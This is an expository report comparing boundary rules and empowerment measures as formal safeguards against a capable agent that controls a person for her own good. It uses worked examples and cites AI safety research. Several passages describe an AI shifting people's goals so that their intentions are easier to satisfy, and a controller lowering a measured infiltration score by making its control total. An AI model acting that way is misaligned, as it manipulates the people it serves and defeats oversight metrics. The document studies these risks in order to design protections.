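# Empowerment and option preservation compared with boundaries as protections against benevolent control

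## Two ways to protect a person from a well-meaning superior

Boundaries and empowerment are two proposals for limiting what a powerful agent may do to a person it is trying to help. Because the agent wants the person to do well and plans better than she does, it may overrule her, remove choices it thinks are bad for her, or talk her out of them. A boundary rule sets a boundary around the person and forbids the agent to cross it. An empowerment rule lets the agent act anywhere, as long as the person can still bring about many different futures.

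Much work on AI safety aims at systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough, because a powerful system can change what people intend. In the usual model, a human judges the system's behaviour and nothing influences the human's judgement. Their model also includes the system's influence on the human's goals, so a system that optimises for satisfied intentions can succeed by making those intentions easier to satisfy. In their simulations, the humans' goals could shift drastically even when the AI systems were truthful, never coerced anyone, and had ten to a hundred times less influence on human values than other sources did. These simple simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works on real people. The paper proposes making the preservation of human agency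 an objective of its own, separate from serving intent.

To compare the two safeguards, suppose Ana, the person being protected, can choose any of eight plans for her year, and each plan reliably leads to a different outcome. It takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which plan she chose, so her choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The manager who runs her town is more capable than Ana, wishes her well, and thinks, perhaps correctly, that plan 1 is best for her.

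### What counts as paternalism

The philosophical name for this kind of treatment is paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for it. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, when:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the first party does it without the other's consent;
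3. the first party does it only because it believes that this will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin deliberately wrote "without" consent rather than "against" it. Someone who does not know what is happening neither consents nor refuses, so a manager who acts without Ana's knowledge meets the second condition even if she never complains.

Dworkin admits that the first condition is the difficult one. He imagines a father who doubts one child's sense with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to identify any liberty the child has lost. A manager who controls a town can do a lot of this to Ana by deciding what happens to things she relies on but has never owned.

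Dworkin's examples can be separated into three forms of paternalism by what happens to the person's choice. A paternalist can override a choice, as the civil law does when it requires minors to have blood transfusions even where their religion forbids it. A paternalist can remove options, as a state does when it bans a drug it thinks harmful. And a paternalist can steer a person toward one option without removing any others. For example, more patients agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of those who have it survive than when they hear that 10% die, although the facts are the same and they can still refuse.

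Whether steering is paternalism depends on the definition. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, but he doubts that a warning label, or a nudge that only rearranges how choices appear, interferes with anyone's liberty or autonomy. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider first condition, which can be met by interfering with a person's decision-making. This suits Ana's case better, because an agent that can predict how she will respond to each way of presenting the plans may never need to forbid anything. A definition limited to prohibitions would exclude most of what such an agent could do.

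None of this makes every paternalistic act wrong. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody present speaks his language. What Dworkin calls a "soft" paternalist will stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go if he does. A "hard" paternalist will sometimes stop him even if he knows. Dworkin also distinguishes correcting people's means from correcting their ends. The manager's preference for plan 1 could be either kind of correction. Ana may have misjudged where plan 5 leads, or she may understand it perfectly and want something the manager considers foolish. The second case is much more worrying, but a safeguard based only on lines crossed or options lost will treat the two alike.

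### A perimeter or a capacity

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished two political senses of freedom. Negative liberty concerns the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Positive liberty concerns who or what determines what she does. Defenders of negative liberty hold that some part of a person's life must lie beyond public authority, though they disagree about where the boundary is. On this view, blocking "every door but one" in front of someone is wrong even if the prospect behind the last door is noble and the people who arranged it are benevolent.

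One way to protect a person is to define a boundary around her that an artificial agent could respect. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) looks for what cell membranes, garden fences and national borders have in common. Applied to a person, his answer is that the boundary is the set of variables through which she senses and acts, which separate her inner states from the rest of the world. Any influence on her inner states or actions that bypasses her ordinary senses crosses that boundary, so drugging Ana's coffee would count as a crossing but writing her a letter would not. Critch's model for how a capable non-human institution ought to treat individuals is the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics that obliges scientists to respect the autonomy of their human subjects. He also conjectures that boundaries might make a good norm because people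 who disagree about what is good for Ana can still, in principle, check together whether information or causal influence got past her boundary.

The other strategy protects a capacity. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in the house, and without working out how their lives would go with and without one. Being prepared seems worth something in itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a way to measure this in 2005, also in a paper titled *Empowerment*. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account each give their owner more possible things to do next. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later senses. For Ana, it is the most information that her actions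 could carry about later states of the world. Other researchers instead count the outcomes or goals within a person's reach. This report calls all such quantities capacity measures.

Pairing the perimeter with negative liberty and the capacity with positive liberty is wrong, or at least misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) notes that writers sometimes call freedom-as-ability "positive", but that this is very different from what Berlin meant. In the encyclopedia's image, negative liberty is a matter of how many doors are open, while positive liberty has more to do with going through the right doors for the right reasons. A capacity measure counts open doors, so it is closer to negative liberty. Berlin himself included both strategies when he described the freedom that liberals like Mill wanted, measuring it by the strength of the barriers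 against interference and by the number and importance of the paths those barriers keep open.

The two protections differ when nobody created the obstacle. If a snowdrift blocks Ana's front door, then on Berlin's account she is unable to leave, but nobody has made her unfree. Her empowerment still falls, because its calculation doesn't depend on who or what blocked the door. A capacity rule might therefore require a manager to clear the snow, but a boundary rule would not.

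A boundary around Ana's inner states does not stop the manager from rearranging the town or influencing her through letters, signs and conversations, since her senses are where influence is supposed to enter. A capacity measure such as empowerment registers changes in the town but does not penalize intrusion itself. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent can raise its empowerment by modifying its own sensors and actuators. A manager told only to raise Ana's empowerment could therefore have her hearing improved without asking her. Salge and colleagues also write that empowerment concerns an agent's ability to change its future, whether or not the agent is actually doing so.

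Neither strategy, in this first form, addresses who governs the person. Berlin observed that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, so "how far does government interfere with me?" and "who governs me?" can have unrelated answers. A person can therefore have many options and still be dominated by a benevolent master.

One might then want to protect positive liberty directly, but Berlin's essay is largely a warning about the danger of doing so. The manager says that Ana would choose plan 1 if she knew what the manager knows. That may be true, and Berlin allows that it can sometimes justify coercing her. But it is easy to go from there to saying that her "real" self has already chosen plan 1, so forcing it on her is not coercion at all. Her actual wishes then no longer count. To avoid this, the philosopher John Christman looks at how a desire came about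 and ignores its content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty describes. Ana is free in choosing plan 1 if she knew of other reasonable plans, could really have had them, and weighed them for herself. She is unfree if someone produced the desire by indoctrination or deceit. This looks like the right test for steering, but it is much harder to write as a formula than a boundary or a number of bits.

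### Tools for the comparison

The formal definitions use four terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including which roads are open in January, how much money Ana has in the bank, and what she believes about plan 5. An action is something an agent does in a state, such as Ana's signing up for plan 3. A policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to situations, such as "plan 3 if the winter is mild, otherwise plan 6". A probability model of the world gives the chance of each next state for every state and action. In Ana's town, plan 3 leads to outcome 3 with probability 1, and the other seven plans work the same way.

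Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If Ana is equally likely to choose any of the eight plans, the entropy of her choice is 3 bits. If she chooses plan 1 half the time and splits the remaining half evenly among the other seven, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits. If she always chooses plan 1, the entropy is zero.

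Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Let X be Ana's plan and Y the outcome of her year, and suppose she chooses evenly. With reliable plans, knowing the plan settles the outcome, and the mutual information is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the plans led in pairs to the same outcome, there would be four outcomes and 2 bits. If the town drew her outcome by lot whatever she chose, the figure would be 3 − 3 = 0.

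Mutual information has two properties that cause trouble later. First, it depends on how Ana behaves as well as on what she could do. If she always takes plan 1, her plan and her outcome share zero bits, even though all eight plans are still available to her. Empowerment avoids this by taking the maximum over every possible way of choosing, called the channel capacity, while effective empowerment uses the value for the way she does choose. Second, mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so, as Klyubin and colleagues stress, it does not show the direction of cause. It also does not show who made a choice. If the manager draws a plan for Ana by lot every January and she obeys, her actions and outcomes still share 3 bits.

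The last tool is the baseline, the comparison case for measuring a loss. Suppose the manager closes the road that plan 4 needs, a week before a landslide would have buried it. Ana has lost a plan compared with last month, but after that week she will have lost nothing compared with a world in which the manager did nothing, because the landslide would have blocked the road anyway.

### The manager's moves

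Plan 8 differs from the others in one respect: Ana could never undo it. With that added, the manager has these moves available.

- Reorder the menu, so that plan 1 comes first on the form where Ana registers her choice.
- Persuade Ana, using only true statements, that plan 1 would suit her.
- Forbid plan 8, on the ground that it is irreversible.
- Buy up the roads that Ana's plans depend on, and decide from then on who may use them.
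- Add trivial choices, such as a dozen colours for the cover of the form.

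## Boundary non-crossing: how it is defined

A rule against crossing Ana's boundary needs a definition of crossing that someone could check without first deciding what is good for her. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022) supplies one. It starts from what he calls a living system, which could be Ana, a bacterium or a country. The system's boundary and insides together make decisions that keep them separate from everything else, so in Critch's sense a system survives by continuing to make decisions.

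### Four parts and four missing arrows

Let W be the state of the world. Critch models history as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one, and he divides W into four parts:

- E, the environment: the town, its roads, the manager, a letter on the doormat.
- P, the passive boundary: the boundary features that mainly the environment controls, which amount to Ana's perceptions.
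- A, the active boundary: the boundary features that mainly her insides control, which amount to her actions.
- V, the viscera: her inner states, including her beliefs, memories and intentions.

Every feature of the world belongs to exactly one part, and the parts need not be regions of space. The word "mainly" leaves some cases unclear, such as the position of Ana's hand while somebody is shaking it.

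Non-crossing requires four causal arrows to be missing between one moment and the next: from E to V, from E to A, from V to E, and from V to P. A letter that persuades Ana to change her plan uses none of these arrows. It changes what reaches her eyes (P), which changes her beliefs (V), which move her hand (A), which changes the form (E). A drug in her coffee uses the arrow from E to V, and a machine that moves her hand uses the one from E to A.

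Each arrow takes one tick of a clock, so the ticks must be short. If each tick lasted a day, Ana could read a letter at noon and answer it by three, and the environment would seem to have affected her reply without going through her senses. David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher who adopted Critch's mathematics for his own plan, calls the single global clock "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). He would rather record only the causal order of events.

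No real person fits the diagram exactly. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Chris Lakin's plain-language account of Critch's post, mentions airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control, and brain waves, which spread into the surroundings. So Critch measures how much influence bypasses the boundary.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

His measure is conditional mutual information,

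$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z),$$

which is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Critch writes it as Mut and defines two quantities with it:

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, (V_t,A_t,P_t)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) := \operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, (A_t,P_t,E_t)\big)$$

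Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg is a function that combines the values for separate moments, such as an average or a maximum.

An observer who knows Ana's current inner states, actions and sensations might still predict her next inner state and action better by also looking at the environment. The first formula measures this improvement, called infiltration. If all outside influence arrives through her senses, looking at the environment doesn't improve the prediction. A persuasive letter produces no infiltration, because the observer already knows what she sees on the page.

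Exfiltration is the opposite flow, in which information leaves a person without passing through her actions. If Ana privately decides something by a mental coin toss and the manager's scanner records the decision before she acts on it, one bit has been exfiltrated. Critch calls a boundary with zero infiltration and zero exfiltration a perfect information boundary. Lakin counts only infiltration as a boundary violation and treats exfiltration as a privacy issue.

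A small example shows what the first formula measures. Each evening Ana decides at random, with equal odds, whether to walk the next day or stay in, and nothing she senses overnight changes her mind. The manager thinks walking is good for her and has attached a device that can move her legs. Every night the device turns on with probability one half. If it is on, Ana walks the next day whatever she decided. Otherwise, she does what she decided. She cannot sense whether the device is on, and it affects nothing else inside her.

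Take first an observer who knows all about Ana but nothing about the device. On evenings when she has decided to walk, this observer is certain that she will, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. On evenings when she has decided to stay in, she is as likely to walk as not, so it is 1 bit. The two kinds of evening are equally common, which gives an average of 0.5 bits. An observer who can also see the device has no uncertainty left. The infiltration is therefore

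$$0.5 - 0 = 0.5 \text{ bits per day}.$$

It is the same every day, so averaging over time and taking the maximum give the same answer.

### Describing Ana as someone who decides

Critch connects infiltration to decision-making through what he calls a decision rule, a function

$$r: V\times A\times P \to \Delta(V\times A),$$

where Δ(V × A) is the set of probability distributions over inner states and actions. The rule takes Ana's present inner state, action and perception and gives the probabilities of her next inner state and action. It does not take E as an input. The real world may be less considerate, so its transition function, T, takes all four parts.

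The description error of r is a measure of how badly it predicts what T actually produces. One of Critch's examples is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how surprising the real outcomes are to someone who predicts them with r. Whatever measure one picks, he requires it to be zero exactly when the rule and the world agree:

$$P(v',a'\mid v,a,p,e) = r(v,a,p)(v',a') \quad\text{for all } v,a,p,e,v',a'.$$

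The environment's state e appears only on the left of this equation. So if the equation holds, then once v, a and p are fixed, no change in the environment alters the probabilities of what Ana thinks or does next, which means the conditional mutual information in the first formula is zero. Zero description error at every moment therefore implies zero infiltration.

With KL divergence the link is tighter, because infiltration at a given moment equals the average error of the best possible decision rule. For Ana and her device, the rule "she does what she decided" gives probability zero to what happens on one day in four, so its KL error is infinite. Under the best rule, Ana appears weak-willed: she always walks when she decided to walk, but also walks half the time when she decided to stay in. The error of this rule is 0.5 bits, the same as the infiltration.

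The converse does not hold. If the manager leaves the device on nine nights in ten, infiltration falls to about 0.23 bits, because the observer can now guess fairly well that Ana will walk. If it is on every night, infiltration is zero, the same as for a free woman who likes walking, even though the manager completely controls Ana's legs. Description error can still detect the device if one reads Critch's condition strictly, since "for all e" includes states of the world in which the device is off, even if they never occur. Infiltration, however, averages over the histories in φ, and if the device is on in all of them, the environment has no variation for Ana's behaviour to follow.

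The obvious fix is to intervene by turning the device off and seeing whether Ana's behaviour changes. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) develops a measure of this kind, which treats an agent and its environment as two systems that perturb each other and assesses the influence in each direction. A safeguard for Ana would need a similar measure, because otherwise a manager could lower the measured infiltration by making its control more complete.

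Critch also stresses that description error concerns how well a rule predicts a system, not how well the system decides. If Ana picks plan 5 for silly reasons, a rule that includes those reasons describes her perfectly well, and her boundary is as intact as a wise person's. This is attractive in a protection against paternalism, because the manager cannot argue that Ana's poor judgement leaves her with less of a boundary to respect.

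### Crossings that a person opens herself

People sometimes want their boundaries crossed. Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms that open their membranes to each other to exchange DNA. Each one's decision rule includes opening its membrane. If the first opens its own membrane in a way that leaves the second's rule running, and that rule then opens the second's membrane too, Critch counts this as a crossing but not a violation, because it followed the second organism's own decision rule.

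In the 2024 dialogue, Davidad gives the human example of a patient who may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A guardian that only kept blades away from skin would prevent the operation. He thinks Critch's wider idea of "boundary protocols", procedures by which boundaries open and close, would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he does not know how to work out the mathematics. The infiltration formula has no term for permission, so a sedative that Ana asked for can produce the same number of bits of infiltration as one that the manager slipped into her coffee.

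A system can open its boundary "in accordance with the decision rule" without consenting. Many viruses enter a cell without breaking its membrane, because the cell's own machinery takes them in, much as it takes in nutrients. If a decision rule only describes what a system does, the cell has opened itself to the virus in accordance with its rule. Most people would want to say the cell was tricked, but that requires some idea of what the cell's rule is for, or what a person would object to. Critch's definition deliberately leaves this out.

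### Davidad's version, and what he wanted it for

Davidad gave his own definition in a January 2024 reply, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists. He uses two models of the same world. One is a detailed physical model, and the other is an abstract causal model containing Ana, her perceptions and her actions. In the abstract model, arrows cross Ana's boundary only through her perceptions and actions. An action in the physical model pierces the boundary if it makes the abstract model predict worse than it otherwise would have.

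Predictions can get worse even when nothing has crossed the boundary, for instance because Ana is having an unusual week. So davidad compares the model's error with that of the best model that uses the same division into parts but allows any arrows across the boundary. Ana's boundary has been crossed if the second model predicts much better because it includes an arrow from the manager's device straight to her legs, but not if neither model can predict her week.

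This version better handles the device that never turns off. It compares what happened with what would have happened without the manager's act, and davidad takes the abstract model to represent how people typically work. In that model, people's legs generally do what they decide, so installing the device causes a large error that the rival model avoids. However, somebody has to choose the model of a typical person, and the verdicts depend on that choice. Davidad judged that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, that advertising might, and that sealing someone in with concrete probably does.

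He wanted boundaries as part of a minimal safety specification. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed checking an AI system's plans mathematically against a model of the world before anyone carried them out. The check needs a formal statement of what the plans must avoid. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) is that a usable statement exists without a full theory of human values. More exactly, there is a set of features of finite stretches of history that humans can understand, each with a value in (−∞, 0], such that:

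- if all of them are close to 0, humanity very probably survives;
- keeping them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, with technology within scientific reach.

Davidad expected boundaries to supply such features. He was looking for a property Q that lies between two extremes:

$$\text{all principles that human CEV would endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}.$$

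CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Satisfying CEV would guarantee a condition, Q, which would in turn guarantee survival. The post *Safety First* relays an analogy with hearing, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your ears by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

The same post reports that an AI under this specification could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not cure their cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Davidad never meant boundaries to cover everything, and he agreed in 2024 that clean air and water would need separate specifications. By March of that year he described the 2022 draft as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI. He still wanted boundaries to formalise prohibitions on "doing harm, disrespecting autonomy",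 and perhaps on excluding people from cooperation.

Survival and autonomy are very different standards. The hypothesis could be true, with a Q that reliably keeps everyone alive, even in a town where the manager controls everything the residents do. Evidence that boundaries are sufficient for davidad's original purpose would therefore be little evidence that they are sufficient for Ana's.

### Can a boundary follow someone who moves?

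Critch describes his boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two others statistically. If z is the inside, s the outside and b the blanket, then

$$p(s,z\mid b) = p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b),$$

so anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing about the inside by looking at the outside. Critch's version is directed because it distinguishes inputs from outputs, and approximate because it tolerates some leakage.

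In November 2023 Abram Demski published *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, which presents an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument uses a physical model of the world, a network whose nodes are something like small patches of space at particular times. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these nodes. For example, Ana might turn left at a corner if the right-hand street is icy, so the patch outside the bakery at five past nine contains her in some histories and empty air in others. No fixed set of patches contains all of Ana and nothing else, unless her path is certain in advance. Observing which way she went does not help, because the blanket is fixed in the model before anyone fills in the values.

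Someone who builds the network with a node that means "Ana, wherever she is" must already have identified her in the physics, so they no longer need a blanket to find her.

The researcher John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes the two sides independent, not just a set of nodes in the original network. It can even be computed from the nodes in a complicated way, like the temperature of Ana's skin wherever her skin is. Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed", saying he had needlessly assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

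The retraction left some problems unresolved. Wentworth granted that the simplest set-up lacks something to specify where the agent is. Demski pointed out that an arbitrary computed variable may have no clear place in a network of causes and effects, which Critch's definition needs in order to distinguish inputs from outputs. The original argument doesn't prove that blankets cannot follow Ana, but it still gives reason to doubt that anyone can derive both her boundary and the causal directions Critch needs from the physics alone.

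Davidad's plan avoids some of this difficulty because his boundaries are part of an abstract model from the start. He intends people to help build that model, so a person can identify and label Ana. That works, but it is the second option Demski described, since the blanket is no longer used to find her.

### Who chooses the boundary

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion through a philosophical critique of the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how organisms and other self-organising systems persist. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, useful to the scientist who built the model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world between an organism and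 its surroundings. The mathematics establishes only the first kind. Getting to the second takes further assumptions, and the philosophical conclusions depend on them.

This criticism also applies to Critch's hope that people with different values could check a boundary together, although he is not its target. He rejects the idea that living systems minimise free energy, and he builds his definition separately from Pearl's causal models. Once someone has divided the world into V, A, P and E, people can use his formulas to calculate that division's leakage in bits. They can do the same for Ana together with her house, or for her left hand alone, but the formulas do not determine which of these a manager must respect.

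Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work within Friston's tradition but concede that every microscopic element has a blanket at every instant, so having one cannot be what makes something an object. They add a principle of simplicity, under which the best division is the one that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. Their algorithm labels each element as inside, boundary or outside and lets the labels change over time, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle and a simulated cell, among other examples. This is good evidence that a formal definition of boundaries can apply to very different systems. It also supports Bruineberg and colleagues, because identifying the object depends on the added principle, and a principle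 that works on a fuse may not place a person's boundary where her autonomy requires it.

Other recent work makes separation a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) allows any boundary that leaks less than a small amount ε, and searches for such boundaries in unlabelled data from simulated agents. The algorithm soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted, and it also merged agents that behaved identically. Ana depends on the manager's town for nearly everything, so a method like this might well classify her and the manager as one system, with no boundary between them to protect.

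Zarncke's other difficulty is that nobody can observe the inside of a human being in enough detail. This is a serious problem for measuring infiltration, because the formula assumes that the observer knows V completely. Suppose Ana read a letter yesterday and acts on it today, and the observer has no record of her memory. The letter, still lying on the table, helps to predict what she does, so the estimate shows infiltration even though the letter reached her through her eyes. To measure infiltration correctly, the manager would have to monitor her mind closely, which means a great deal of exfiltration. The calculations are hard even in simulations with full access. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests whether a blanket separates the inside of a simulated chemical spot from the outside. It uses simplified summaries because estimates of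 this kind degrade sharply as the number of variables grows.

The boundary itself may also move. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) argues that when people hand part of a task to an intelligent tool, they stop controlling some actions and attending to some signals, so their blanket "pulls in". The paper links such changes to loss of agency and autonomy. If Ana lets the manager handle her post, her correspondence is no longer among the things she senses and does. A rule that protects her current boundary then protects less of her life than it did before, even though the manager has not crossed that boundary.

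*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates the two properties this comparison depends on. It uses "agenthood" for having a stable division between inside and outside, and "agency" for making a difference to what happens outside, which it measures as empowerment. A system with only one possible action can have agenthood without agency, because its boundary is intact but its empowerment is zero bits.

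## Empowerment: a person's influence measured in bits

Designers who want an artificial creature to behave sensibly usually write a utility function, a rule that scores every situation, and adjust it for each new case. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as one score for all cases. Empowerment is a channel capacity, where a channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs, possibly with errors. The inputs are sequences of actions, the outputs are what the agent later senses, and the world is the channel.

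With states of the world in place of sensations, the definition is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n\mid s)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}\mid s),$$

where s is the present state, Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S₍t+n₎ is the state n steps later, and p(aⁿ | s) is a way of choosing among the sequences, given as probabilities. The choice between sensations and states matters a little. As Salge and colleagues put it, the original measure covers both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. If Ana's letter to the council moves a bus stop and she never finds out, the sensory version gives her no credit for it, but the version with states does.

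Because the score uses the maximum, it doesn't depend on Ana's actual habits, and nobody expects her to choose in the way that achieves it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates this with a cliff. An agent built to maximise its empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump off, because jumping is one more thing it could do. It won't jump, because it would be injured at the bottom and could do very little there. The maximising distribution includes the jump, but the agent uses that distribution only to score the places it might stand, and then heads for the places with high scores. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the distribution "a device for scoring the state".

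### Reliable plans and unreliable ones

With eight reliable plans, Ana has 3 bits of empowerment, because an even choice among them carries 3 bits and eight outcomes can't hold more uncertainty than that. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes a person can reach. So if the manager removes one of the eight plans, Ana loses 3 − log₂ 7 ≈ 0.19 bits, whether it was the plan she cared about most or one she would never have considered.

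Now suppose she has only two plans, and each misfires 10% of the time, producing the other plan's outcome. Once her plan is known, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(S\mid A) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

Two outcomes can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and an even choice between the plans reaches that too. Her empowerment is therefore

$$1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

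Ana gets what she chose nine times in ten, yet she has lost almost half of her one bit of empowerment. If a misfire instead led to a third, recognisable outcome, such as a refund, her empowerment would be 0.9 bits with the same success rate. Empowerment depends on how well her choice can be inferred from the outcome, which is related to how often she gets what she wants but isn't the same thing.

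The mix of plans that carries the most information need not be even. Suppose plan A always works, while plan B works half the time and otherwise gives plan A's outcome. An even split carries about 0.311 bits, while choosing plan A 60% of the time carries about 0.322 bits, which is the maximum. Plan A gets more weight because it is a more reliable signal, regardless of which plan is better for Ana.

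### How far ahead to look

Somebody also has to choose n, the time horizon. If all eight plans begin with the same month of paperwork, Ana has 0 bits at a horizon of one month, because her choice of plan hasn't changed anything yet. At a horizon of one year she has 3 bits. Over two years she has 6 bits if the final state keeps a trace of both years' plans, which makes 64 end states possible, but still only 3 if each year's plan wipes out the effects of the last one, because empowerment depends only on the end states she can reach.

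Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the calculation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet or prevent a fall. It would need a far longer horizon to accept something like environmental law, their example, which restricts people now and helps them later. The manager's choice of horizon can determine whether a restriction counts as harming or helping Ana.

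Under the original definition, Ana must also commit to her whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss in June decides which of two gates leads to the coast and which to the hills. If she has to pick a gate in January, her choice carries 0 bits about where she will end up. If she can read the signs on the gates first, it carries 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this closed-loop form, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. It never gives a lower score than the original, and it suits people better because they act on what they observe along the way.

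### Computing it

The standard method for computing empowerment in small problems is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from 1972. It starts with some distribution over action sequences, works out how distinctive each sequence's results are, shifts probability towards the sequences with more distinctive results, and repeats. The problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies the algorithm to each state separately, since one state's empowerment can be computed without knowing its neighbours'.

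Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many sequences of actions. If Ana had eight options every month, she would have 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible sequences in a year. One shortcut is to sample some sequences and count the different states they lead to, but Salge and Polani warn that this works only where states are discrete, chance plays no part and the possibilities don't spread out too much. Most recent work instead trains a neural network to estimate the mutual information from recorded behaviour, but this usually changes what is being measured.

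### What Ana could do and what she does

Recordings show only what people actually do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore drop the maximum and define effective empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\,S^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here π_H is the person's actual policy, π_R is the assistant's policy, Aᴴ is the person's action, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the average number of steps, which is about a hundred at γ = 0.99.

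If Ana picks the first of her two unreliable plans 90% of the time, its outcome occurs 82% of the time. The uncertainty is then 0.680 bits, and her choice carries 0.680 − 0.469 ≈ 0.21 bits. Her empowerment is still 0.531 bits. For a given action and horizon, the information her choice carries can never exceed her empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing, including hers.

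Myers and colleagues see an advantage in this, since an assistant that raises effective empowerment concentrates on futures the person is heading for rather than ones she ignores. But the measure gives odd results for people with settled purposes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to act predictably, while maximizing this information requires randomness. If Ana knows what she wants and never wavers, her effective empowerment is zero, and it would rise if she began to waver.

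### From a robot's own drive to a duty towards people

In the early work, the agent maximises its own empowerment. Simulated agents that do this balance pendulums and keep a bicycle upright without being told to, because an upright bicycle can go to more places than a fallen one. But such an agent has no reason to protect anyone else. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot switches off, and so loses its empowerment, whenever a person comes too close. If it maximised its own empowerment, it would keep away from people.

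Their 2017 proposal applies the same formula to the human's actions. The robot chooses its own actions to maintain the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's senses. They offer this as a rough equivalent of Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm. The robot's own empowerment corresponds to the Third Law, on self-preservation. For the Second Law, on obedience, they use transfer empowerment, which is the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's senses. It is high when the robot responds consistently to what the person does. A robot could apply all three without understanding words such as "harm".

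In one example, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot goes there, but only if the person is near enough to want to pass. It also avoids standing right next to the person, where it would get in the way. Nobody programmed either behaviour as a rule, but the robot needs a good model of the person, including what she can do and perceive. Salge and Polani don't claim that the three quantities add up to an ethics for robots.

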